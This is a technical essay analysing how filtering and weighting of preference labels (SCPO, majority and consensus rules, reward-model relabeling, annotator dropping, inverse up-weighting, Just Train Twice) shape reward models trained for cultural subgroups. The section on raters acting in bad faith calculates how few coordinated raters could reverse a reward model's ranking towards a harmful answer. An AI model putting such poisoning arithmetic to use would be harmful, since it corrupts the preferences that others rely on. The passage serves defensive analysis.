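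Some reversals do much more harm than others. Subtracting neighbouring values in the column of pairs kept shows how often PRISM's annotators agreed with the OpenAssistant model at each confidence level.

| Probability the global model gives its favourite | Share of pairs | Annotators who chose that favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 18% | 52% |
| 60–70% | 16% | 53% |
| 70–80% | 15% | 55% |
| 80–90% | 16% | 55% |
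| 90–100% | 35% | 70% |

Where the global model has almost no confidence in its ranking, the annotators split almost evenly, so reversing the ranking barely lowers accuracy. Reversing all of its rankings would lower accuracy on these pairs by 18 points, 14 of them from the most confident rankings, in the last row. Reversing only the rest would lower it by about four.

Down-weighting protects those confident rankings. Without weights, pairs with g below 0.1 supply roughly a third of the total pull on the rewards when training begins at τ = 0.5. With β at 1, they supply about a twentieth, while pairs with g between 0.4 and 0.5 supply about 40%. (These estimates treat each tenth of the range as if all its pairs had the middle value of g.)

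Fine-tuning starts from the global model's rewards, so training must close the existing gap before it can reverse a ranking. For the New Zealander's question about gender studies, the preferred answer starts 0.29 behind. In the Japanese example, it starts 6.25 behind, and the weighted pull towards closing that gap is only 0.002. A short weighted run therefore tends to reverse near-ties first and may end before it reverses the confident rankings.

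This protection alone does not make the training useful. The OpenAssistant models finished about four points above the unmodified global model, so they must have learned something beyond reversal, such as a style that the annotators liked and the global model scored too low. The Tülu models finished at 61.36%, below both the unmodified model's 62.55% and the 62.86% from plain fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfits when it has fewer pairs. They tried several learning rates and step limits for Tülu, but the results don't show which ones they used, and a model that training barely changed would also have finished close to 62.55%.

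### How long the protection lasts

The weights' effect may fade if training continues, as it did when Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs. Deleting examples had a lasting effect in their study. When they removed some of the cat or dog images, the trained network assigned more test images to the class with more images left, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. SCPO's filter deletes examples, and the down-weighting that limits the damage is a loss weight, so the filter's effect may outlast the down-weighting's.

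Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They studied linear models on separable data, which some setting of the model classifies without error, and proved that the weights affect how quickly training approaches its final decision boundary but not where that boundary lies. Their bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the bound reached after a thousand steps takes a million steps. When the data are not separable, the weights continue to influence the solution.

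The filtered set at τ = 0.5 is separable by construction, because reversing the global model ranks every pair in it correctly. Xu and colleagues expect the effect of weighting to fade when the data are separable, which is true here from the start, although their theorem covers linear models and not a fine-tuned language model.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the start of training with a small network and images of four digits, using 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the others. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With larger weights on the rare digits, it learned all four by about step 70. In a simplified mathematical model, both methods reached the same end point, and the weights changed only the order in which the network learned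 the distinctions. SCPO's weights would likewise determine which rankings training reverses first.

The runs in the Oh experiment were probably short enough for this order to matter. A third of an average country's pairs survive the filter, and a Tülu run of the maximum length goes through them about 14 times. Under the most extreme weights, the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's fine-tuned BERT took more than 100 passes to settle, although developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Model size may also matter. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reports earlier findings that larger models respond less to loss weights, yet the weights raised accuracy by 22 points for Tülu and 16 for the smaller OpenAssistant model. Tülu had more accuracy to recover, so the comparison doesn't settle whether size matters.

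If training did continue until the weights and labels determined the result, the tuned settings (τ = 0.7, β = 1) would make the model lean towards the global ranking where P is between 0.3 and 0.7. Both labels survive in that range, and the weights favour the global side. Outside it, the model would reverse the global ranking, because only opposing labels survive. It would therefore follow the global model's uncertain predictions and reverse its confident ones, which is the opposite of what Oh and colleagues intend.

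A developer could track agreement accuracy during training and stop when it begins to fall, or change the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that losses that fall more slowly for confidently correct predictions respond better to weights, even in models large enough to fit all their data. But making the weights' effect last would not supply the missing labels, because at τ = 0.5 every remaining label would still disagree with the global model.

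### The data-efficiency claim

*Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* claimed that the method was up to three times as data-efficient as fine-tuning on all the pairs. The later paper's range of 170% to 280% also measures only how much data the filter removes, so it is evidence of efficiency only if a model trained on the smaller set is at least as good.

For Tülu, where the filter keeps about a third of the pairs, filtering and weighting together do worse than fine-tuning on all of them. They also do worse than the unmodified global model, which uses no country data. The evidence for filtering is better when it removes fewer pairs. With 58% of the pairs, tuned SCPO scored 63.42% on OpenAssistant, 1.3 points more than plain fine-tuning on the full set, though the researchers chose SCPO's settings on the test pairs. At τ = 0.5, with 41% of the pairs, the lead was 0.6 points.

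Even if the scores matched, it would be unclear how much of the saving came from the filter. Discarding 42% of the pairs at random lowered the accuracy of down-weighted training by less than a point, so much of the data may be redundant under any method. A fair test would train plain models on random subsets of increasing size and find how many pairs they need to match SCPO. Filtering also makes the remaining pairs repeat more often within the same maximum number of steps, so the weights may stop protecting the confident rankings sooner.

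### Keeping surprising labels without reversing the model

A statistical method from *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) concentrates training on surprising labels without changing what the model learns. It uses a preliminary model to decide which examples to keep. It randomly discards most of the examples whose labels the preliminary model assigns high probability, but keeps some of them. A correction after training removes the bias this selection introduces. *Conditional Density Estimation via Weighted Logistic Regressions* (2020) borrows the method and includes the correction, but the τ filter has no equivalent step.

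Applied to preference pairs, the method would keep each pair with probability 1 − g. In the example with P = 0.2 and Q = 0.1, it would keep on average eight of the ten votes for A and 18 of the ninety for B. The odds for A in this sample are 8 / 18, or 0.44, compared with true odds of 10 / 90. Multiplying by the global model's odds of 0.25 gives 0.11, which is exactly the subgroup's 10 / 90. In general,

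subgroup's log-odds = log-odds in the sample + global model's log-odds.

To make the correction, the developer would add the global model's reward to the reward learned from the sample. With the OpenAssistant model, this method would keep about 43% of the PRISM pairs, an estimate interpolated from the published shares. That is close to the 41% that remain at τ = 0.5, but with Q as the target.

*Local case-control sampling* shows that, for a correctly specified logistic model, the estimate from the sampled pairs has exactly twice the variance of one based on all the data. The paper's guarantees assume that the preliminary model becomes accurate for the population in question, but a global reward model does not become more accurate for Canadians as Canadian data accumulate. The correction in the formula still holds for any P strictly between 0 and 1, provided the trained model is flexible enough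 to learn the log-odds in the sample.

A simpler alternative is to select pairs by P, regardless of the label, for example by keeping every pair with P between 0.3 and 0.7. This would retain about 34% of the PRISM pairs and leave both sides in proportion, so the target on those pairs would again be Q. The developer could also select the pairs before paying anyone to judge the answers, because P depends only on the global model's scores. But the training set would contain no evidence about the answers on which the global model is confident, so the subgroup model might keep its mistakes there, including the one in the Japanese example. Oh and colleagues tested neither alternative.

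## Removing disagreement as noise

A more common filter does the opposite. It drops the labels on which people disagree with one another, or with a model, and trains on the rest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers currently train on the majority's label and filter or down-weight the items that annotators dispute. The filter has four versions: dropping pairs without a consensus, replacing individual labels with the majority's, dropping or flipping labels that a reward model contradicts, and dropping whole annotators who seem unreliable. Oh and colleagues tested none of these, and PRISM would allow only the last two because it has one rater per pair.

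### Consensus and majority rules

The original release of HelpSteer2, one of the datasets examined in *Diverging Preferences*, left out examples on which the raters differed too widely. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule to build a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students labelled each pair against a written criterion, and the researchers removed 15% of the samples because the labels conflicted. This removed no preferences from the training data, since the benchmark is a test set, but it means the benchmark doesn't penalize reward models for handling disputed pairs badly.

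A majority rule keeps every pair but gives it the label that most raters chose and discards any dissenting labels.

To see how much a minority loses, suppose that 80% of a population prefer a direct answer to some kind of question and 20% prefer a non-committal one. Everyone is perfectly consistent, and three people drawn at random label each pair. The minority's answer wins the vote if at least two of the three belong to the minority, which has a probability of

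3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

A unanimity rule keeps the minority's label only if all three raters belong to the minority, which happens for 0.2³, or 0.8%, of pairs. All three belong to the majority for 0.8³, or 51.2%, of pairs. The rule therefore discards 48% of pairs, and the minority supplies 1.5% of the remaining labels.

| Treatment | Labels kept | Minority's share of them | Reward gap at the optimum |
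|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, no filter | 100% | 20% | 1.39 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 10.4% | 2.15 |
| Unanimity of three | 52% | 1.5% | 4.16 |
| One rater, drop labels that the model contradicts | 80% | 0% | no limit |
| One rater, flip labels that the model contradicts | 100% | 0% | no limit |

The last two rows assume a reward model that has already learned the pooled 80% share and so contradicts every minority label. In the unanimity row, a filter with n raters multiplies the population's log-odds by n, so adding raters shrinks the minority's share. With five raters, the minority wins 5.8% of majority votes and supplies 0.1% of unanimous labels. No later step can recover what the filter removed. After a three-rater unanimity filter, even an assistant trained with the proportional penalty that Slocum and colleagues propose would give the non-committal answer 1.5% of the time instead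 of 20%.

The same numbers are also the best argument for these rules. Suppose instead that one answer is correct and each rater independently picks the wrong one 20% of the time. Majority voting then cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and keeping only unanimous pairs cuts it to 1.5%. Three labels on a pair look the same in both cases, so the developer needs other information to tell which case applies.

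The effect of these rules also depends on who the raters are. In the invented example where 70% of Canadians prefer answer B about Nietzsche, a majority vote among three Canadians would favour B 78% of the time, and 93% of unanimous three-person Canadian panels would favour B. Both rules exaggerate the Canadian majority without reversing it. If the developer instead draws raters from a pool in which 80% prefer A, the same rules remove most of the labels for B. A developer building a Canadian model should therefore look for consensus among Canadians only, even though this suppresses minorities within Canada.

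### What voting did to trained models

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three BERT-based classifiers trained on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. One classifier learned the majority label, another learned the share of annotators who chose each label, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs. The last column of the table gives each classifier's average confidence in its wrong predictions on posts where annotators were split between hate speech and offensive.

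| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Shares of annotators | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues blame majority voting for the poor accuracy on disputed posts. Their results don't establish that, because the two classifiers that kept the individual labels did no better. The test also scores predictions against the majority label, which is unreliable for these posts. If 60% of the population would call a post offensive and 40% would call it hate speech, the majority label from a two-to-one split among three raters matches the population's majority only 60% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the population's majority label would therefore score 60% on such posts, close to the figures in the table.

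The difference in confidence is better evidence. Majority labels should make a model overconfident, as the widening reward gap in the three-rater example suggests. The classifier trained on them was indeed the most confident in its mistakes. Limiting the test set to unanimous posts would also have hidden the errors on disputed posts, raising the reported accuracy from 69% to 80%.

HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, which provides an unusual way to check whether disagreement comes from carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who disagreed over whether a post was hate speech or merely offensive. For each pair, they divided the number of words both annotators had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was at least 0.5 for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These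 annotators had evidently read the post and disagreed about when offensive language becomes hate speech, although some may still have clicked the wrong label by mistake. The dataset has no demographic information, so it is unknown whether these differences are between cultures or only between individuals.

A second experiment varied both the raters and how their disagreements were handled. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers for toxicity on a five-point scale. The researchers prepared the ratings in five ways and used DPO to fine-tune seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new answers. In the table, a more negative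 change means less toxic answers. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity | Approximate number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 at most |
| One rater at random | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus only | −0.039 | 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that consensus filtering weakens training. However, having less data would explain the full-consensus result equally well. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so the filter left only about 260, and the experiment did not include a random subset of that size for comparison. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both leave one rating per answer. Averaging did much better than majority voting, and almost as well as keeping all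 the ratings. One plausible reason is that a single dissenting rater shifts an average but leaves a majority label unchanged.

However, lower toxicity does not mean that a minority is better represented. Men in the study rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced slightly more toxic answers (by 0.035) than models trained on women's. The treatment that reduces toxicity most may be the worst at representing a group that finds fewer answers toxic than others do.

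### Letting a reward model overrule the label

The third version needs only one label per pair, because a model provides the second judgment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest published example, started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million.

The researchers first built a trusted set of labels. Human annotators checked preference pairs under a strict protocol that let them use search engines, run code and consult language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

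The second stage was automated. Pairs whose labels agreed with the best reward model from the first stage stayed unchanged, and language models rejudged the rest. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on the human-checked labels alone and used it in a further filter. A pair passed if its original label agreed with this separate model and with either the language models or the best first-stage reward model. For one experimental model, they added some of the 14 million discarded pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

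Averaged over seven benchmarks, the main model, with eight billion parameters, scored 85.8, and the version with flipped pairs scored 88.6. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 73.8. On the benchmark that tests agreement with real human preferences, the earlier model scored 64.2, the main model 77.3 and the version with flipped pairs 79.8. Cleaning evidently did not make the model worse at predicting people's preferences in general. Part of the gain from flipping could come from the extra data, but quantity alone seems not to help much. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting model.

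Most of the benefit depended on careful human checking. When Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the first stage separately, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by humans raised it by 2.3. In another test, checking by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while checking by annotators who followed the full protocol raised it by 3.2. Filtering by a model is therefore a weak substitute for checking by a person who has time to look things up.

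The second stage probably overruled few labels from people with minority preferences, because Liu and colleagues had put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage. The labels it overruled were mostly machine-generated. The standard for overruling them still came from one team's annotators and protocol, and the benchmark averages do not show how well the final model predicts any particular group's preferences.

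Applying the same rule to a subgroup's labels would be much more damaging. Suppose the global model gives A a 0.2 probability of being preferred to B, while 90 of 100 Canadians prefer A. Dropping every label that the global model contradicts removes those 90 and keeps the ten for B. Flipping those 90 instead produces 100 labels for B. Either way, the Canadian model learns the global ranking, regardless of what Canadians prefer. With the agreement-removing filter at τ = 0.5, it learns the reverse of the global ranking, again regardless of their preferences.

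On PRISM, with the OpenAssistant model as the judge, Mexico would lose the largest share of its labels, because the global model already predicts them least accurately. The remaining labels would contain no direct evidence of the global model's mistakes, including its failure on the Japanese question. A subgroup model that fitted these labels perfectly and ranked new pairs as the global model does would score no better than the global model.

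A developer could avoid this by changing the model that judges the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained its separate reward model on verified human labels, and a Canadian equivalent would be trained on labels that several Canadians had checked. It would then overrule labels that differ from what Canadians prefer, which is closer to the purpose of a Canadian model. But it would need enough checked labels to be reliable, and those may be as scarce as the labels it is meant to clean.

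### Dropping annotators

Some of the evidence for removing unreliable raters comes from PRISM itself. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which a participant had rated nearly identical exchanges twice. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The second case resembles the Nietzsche pair, since a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind. A preference for non-committal answers may therefore be less stable than one rating suggests.

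The researchers read the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and reply were exactly the same. They judged that in 25 of them, including all those with generic content such as greetings, the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot. This suggests dropping greetings before dropping people, because dropping greetings would not remove any group's opinions.

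How a filter recognises an unreliable annotator decides who gets removed. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method for chatbot users, who have no obligation to choose carefully. The chatbot shows each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. The method assumes that

share of choices for the stronger model = ½ + η(μ − ½),

where μ is the share that fully attentive users would give it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1. Training then uses only the labels from users with a high estimated η.

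This works if all attentive users have the same μ, as Cai and Li assume for their analysis. Suppose μ is 0.7, but one group chooses carefully and likes the weaker model's style, so it picks the stronger model only 55% of the time. The formula gives these users an η of 0.25, so they appear to be clicking mostly at random. Cai and Li acknowledge that it can be impossible to distinguish attentiveness from preference using the choices alone, and suggest clustering users when the assumption fails. A developer who estimated μ separately for each country would avoid the most obvious version of the problem.

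Ghafouri and colleagues tested another measure on *PluriHarms*, a dataset in which 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a scale up to 100. For each person, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering out the other half removes people who tend to see less harm. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

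The 18.6% figure needs some caution. The paper's appendix describes a simulation with panels of five and reports counts, not percentages. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half, compared with panels drawn from everyone. The appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and there was no comparison with a random half of the annotators, which would also change some verdicts. The measure of consistency is also doubtful, because widely spread ratings within one theme can reflect a sensible distinction. For example, someone might rate a request for help with a suicidal friend as harmless and a request for suicide methods as very harmful.

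Even so, the experiment shows that filtering for reliability can shift the result towards one opinion. Checking the demographics of the people removed would not have revealed the shift, because sex, race, income and politics explained very little of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than predictions based on consensus, so the disagreement among its annotators was at least partly systematic.

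Attention checks are safer because they don't compare a person's opinions with anyone else's. The longer version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reports that the researchers excluded about a quarter of their recruits before the experiment. They removed people who failed questions that stated the correct response, finished in under five minutes, or gave an answer the same rating on all five scales, which included toxicity and helpfulness. Removing these careless raters let the researchers keep the remaining disagreement with more confidence.

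### Which prompts have a right answer

Filtering is well justified when one answer is better by a standard that everyone accepts. If one program runs and the other crashes, a rater who prefers the one that crashes has probably made a mistake, and removing that label doesn't exclude any culture's views. Ghafouri and colleagues criticize current practice but accept that aggregation recovers the truth when raters share an understanding of the task, have stable views and can express them through the interface. They expect many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer to meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues cite related research in which more data improved the learning of objective preferences but not of subjective ones.

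A developer could therefore sort the prompts first and filter only some of them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models tagged the first-stage pairs by task, by how objective the preference was and by how controversial the subject was. The researchers used the tags to vary the sample and guide annotators, but a developer could also use them to exempt subjective pairs from a consensus rule. People from the subgroup would need to check the tags, since a language model may treat a question as settled when they consider it open.

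Sorting by prompt is still too coarse for many pairs. The question about learning Japanese has no single correct reply, but one of the two answers was plainly broken. Two answers to a factual question may both be correct and differ only in length or tone. It would be better to ask raters separately whether each answer is acceptable and which one they prefer, then apply the consensus rule only to the first question. Written criteria like those in *Omni-Reward* also help by making the question more specific. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and comforting to another, and a more specific question can resolve such disagreements without discarding anyone's label.

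For pairs that remain doubtful, the developer can give the raters more information and ask again. The full protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2* did part of this by letting annotators look up facts and run code. If the raters agree after checking the facts, the dissenting label was a mistake and the developer can correct it. If they still disagree, especially if the dissenters come mostly from one country, removing their labels would discard a preference that the subgroup model is meant to learn.

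## Giving disagreeing pairs more weight

Pooling leaves a small group with little influence on a reward model, and an obvious remedy is to make its disagreements count for more. Oh and colleagues include one version of this in their experiment as a baseline. They multiply each pair's loss by

weight = max((1 − g) / g, 1).

The fraction is the global model's odds against the annotator's choice. For an agreeing pair, the odds are below one, so the maximum sets the weight to one. For a disagreeing pair, the inverse weight equals the odds, which are the reciprocal of SCPO's weight at β = 1. For the Nietzsche pair, g is 0.20, so the weight is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, compared with 0.25 under SCPO. In the Japanese example, the preferred reply's global reward is 6.25 lower than the rejected text's, so the weight is e^6.25, or about 518.

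### A weight without a limit

The formula has no cap on the weight and no temperature setting like SCPO's β to soften it. The weight also multiplies a pull that is already strong. When training begins, the Japanese pair's pull on the rewards is about 517 and the Nietzsche pair's is about 3.3, compared with 1.0 and 0.8 in plain training. If the Japanese pair shared a batch of eight with seven pairs like the Nietzsche one, it would supply 96% of the total pull. Many training algorithms limit the size of a step, but the Japanese pair would still determine the step's direction almost entirely.

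Large weights are common. On 11% of the PRISM training pairs, the OpenAssistant model gives the annotator's choice a probability below 0.1, which means a weight above 9. A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that these pairs supply about 70% of the total pull at the start of training, compared with about a quarter in plain training. The share supplied by agreeing pairs falls from 27% to 4%. (The calculation treats each tenth of the range as if all its pairs had the middle value of g, which understates the most extreme weights.)

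The large weight is useful in the Japanese example because it helps correct the global model's error. But the published divergence scores appear to be these same odds, so the cheesecake answer would count 129 times as much as an agreeing pair, and the Christmas story 152 times.

The baseline therefore tests an extreme form of up-weighting. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* explains only that the baseline is meant to emphasise samples on which the global model and the minority label disagree. The later paper added β to SCPO's weight but left the inverse weight unchanged. With OpenAssistant, the inverse weight averaged 56.6% overall accuracy, below the 62.1% for plain fine-tuning. This result is little evidence of what would happen if disagreeing pairs merely counted double.

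### What up-weighting makes a model learn

The general rule for weighted training shows what the inverse weight aims at when data are plentiful. The ratio of the weights on labels for A and labels for B is now (1 − P) / P, whichever answer the global model ranks first, so

learned log-odds = subgroup's log-odds − global model's log-odds.

The trained model ranks A first whenever Q is greater than P, which means A is more popular in the subgroup than the global model predicts. It does so even if most of the subgroup doesn't prefer A.

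Suppose P is 0.2 and Q is 0.6. The subgroup's odds are 1.5 and the global model's are 0.25. Dividing the subgroup's odds by the global model's gives 6, or a probability of 0.86. This correctly ranks A first but exaggerates the margin. If Q is 0.3, the result is 0.43 / 0.25 = 1.7, or a probability of 0.63, so the model still ranks A first even though 70% of the subgroup prefers B.

| P (global model) | Q (subgroup) | Learned, plain training | Learned, SCPO weight (β = 1) | Learned, inverse weight |
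|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the subgroup exactly matches the global model, so the inverse weight removes the preference. Training an assistant on these rewards would not encourage it to give the answer that four fifths of the subgroup prefer and the global model also scores higher.

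The pair about mowing a lawn is a more serious case. The global model gives a reward of 5.79 to instructions for mowing and −1.93 to a text that merely continues the user's message. Suppose 999 Israelis out of 1,000 choose the instructions and one clicks on the other text by mistake. The mistaken label has a weight of about 2,250, more than the other 999 labels combined, so the model would learn to rank the useless text above the instructions.

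PRISM's labels suggest that such reversals could be frequent. Even where the OpenAssistant model gives one answer a probability above 80%, annotators chose that answer only 55% to 70% of the time. If every such pair had the average share, the training target under the inverse weight would reverse the global ranking on all of them, even though most annotators agreed with that ranking. In practice Q varies from pair to pair, and a short training run may stop long before it reaches the target.

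The results for individual countries differ accordingly. The identity linking the three accuracies implies that the Australian OpenAssistant model reversed 48% of the global model's mismatches with the annotators and 53% of its matches. Its overall accuracy was 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The Chilean model reversed 43% of the mismatches but only 26% of the matches, and its overall accuracy was 60.0%, the same as plain fine-tuning.

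### Just Train Twice

Up-weighting a model's mistakes is an older idea from image and text classification, where it was used to help groups that ordinary training served badly. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known version. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model can do well by relying on the background, but it then misclassifies many waterbirds on land.

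The method first trains a model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples and includes the others once. Every mistake gets the same number of repeats, which was 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for a set of celebrity faces and 6 for each of two text datasets. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and by 16 points on average across the four datasets. Average accuracy was about four points lower than the best result on each dataset.

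Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the number of repeats, along with the other settings, by measuring worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, lower than that of an ordinary model tuned for the worst group. The inverse weight has no repeat count to tune.

The model's mistakes only roughly identified the worst-served group. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the repeated images, and on the other three datasets the worst-served group made up between 2% and 9% of the repeated examples. These figures were still far above the group's share of the training data, which was about 1% in each case. When the researchers replaced each repeated Waterbirds image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The benefit apparently came from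 giving certain groups more weight, and it hardly mattered which of their examples were repeated. A developer who already knows which annotators are Canadian can therefore give them more weight without using a model's mistakes to find them.

The labels also differ in meaning. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, so repeating its label a hundred times teaches the model something true. Members of a subgroup, however, can have different preferences. By the general rule, weighting disagreeing pairs by a fixed factor of λ would reverse the global ranking whenever more than 1 / (1 + λ) of the subgroup's labels oppose it. This threshold is a third of the labels for a factor of 2, 14% for 6 and 1% for 100.

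### What label errors do to up-weighting

Later researchers found that the method depends on clean labels. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022, a different team from SCPO's) repeated the Waterbirds test with some training labels flipped at random. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) did the same with newer methods, including RAD, which retrains only a network's last layer. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group. The first three rows come from the 2022 paper and the last two from the 2024 paper, which used a different training set-up.

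| Method | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Up-weighting by uncertainty | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after correcting labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

With a fifth of the labels flipped, Just Train Twice classified only 13.5% of all test images correctly, in a task where guessing scores 50%. To see why it fell so far below chance, suppose the first model classifies every bird correctly. Out of 100 training images, it appears to be wrong on the 20 with flipped labels. Repeating those a hundred times gives 2,000 copies with the wrong label against 80 images with the right one, so the second model learns to give the opposite answer. Flipped labels did less damage to RAD on an easy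 set of coloured digits, where it lost less than five points with 30% of the labels flipped.

Improving the first model doesn't solve the problem. Stromberg and colleagues point out that a model that resists label errors still disagrees with the flipped labels, and so still selects them for up-weighting. The same would be true of a better global reward model, because errors make up a larger share of the disagreements when fewer real differences remain.

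With the inverse weight, a modest error rate can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone in the subgroup prefers A, the global model gives A a probability of 0.9, and annotators flip 15% of their labels. The learned probability for A is then 0.39. The preference reverses whenever the error rate is higher than the global model's probability for the other answer, so reversal takes the fewest errors when everybody finds one answer clearly better.

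### Raters acting in bad faith

Random mistakes don't all favor the same result, but raters who coordinate can aim for a particular one. The inverse weight would help them most where the global model is most confident. If the global model gives a harmless answer a probability of 0.95 over a harmful one, each vote for the harmful answer gets a weight of 19. The raters would then need slightly more than 5% of the subgroup's labels to reverse the ranking, compared with more than half in plain training and more than 95% with SCPO's weight at β = 1.

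In a small sample, one person may make up 5%. If a country has 20 participants who each supply the same number of labels, two of them acting together control 10% of the labels. If the other 18 agree with the global model, those two could reverse any ranking on which the model is less than 10% uncertain.

Such raters would be hard to tell from a united minority with a sincere but unpopular view. Both groups consistently contradict the global model and agree among themselves. Repeating the labelling exposes careless raters, but both of these groups would give the same answers again and look reliable. To tell them apart, a developer would have to check how people entered the sample, then see whether compatriots recruited separately share the preference. Even that would miss a real minority too small to appear in the second sample.

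Most research on label noise concerns errors spread evenly over the data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test that corrupts up to 60% of the labels in minority subgroups only. This is closer to what a few dishonest raters could do to a small country's data, although the test concerns classification, not preferences.

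### Milder forms of up-weighting

A developer could cap the weight or, as SCPO does, soften it by raising it to the power 1/β, where β is a temperature. The table shows the general rule applied to both.

| Version | Weight, Nietzsche pair | Weight, Japanese pair | Learned, P = 0.2 and Q = 0.3 | Learned, P = 0.2 and Q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Inverse weight | 4 | 518 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
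| Cap of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Temperature β = 2 | 2 | 23 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Temperature β = 4 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

All three milder versions keep B ahead when 70% of the subgroup prefers it. The cap gives better protection against errors and manipulation, because with a cap of 2 at least a third of the labels must disagree with the global model before its ranking changes. A temperature sets no such minimum, and at β = 2 about 9% of the labels could reverse a ranking to which the global model assigns 99% probability.

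Any extra weight still moves the target beyond Q, so it needs a justification. The most plausible is that a short fine-tuning run may stop before reaching the subgroup's preferences, and a small extra weight could make up for this. The Oh experiment didn't test this. A developer testing it should choose the weight by overall accuracy on people whose data was held out of training, because choosing by accuracy on the disagreeing pairs would favour the largest weight available.

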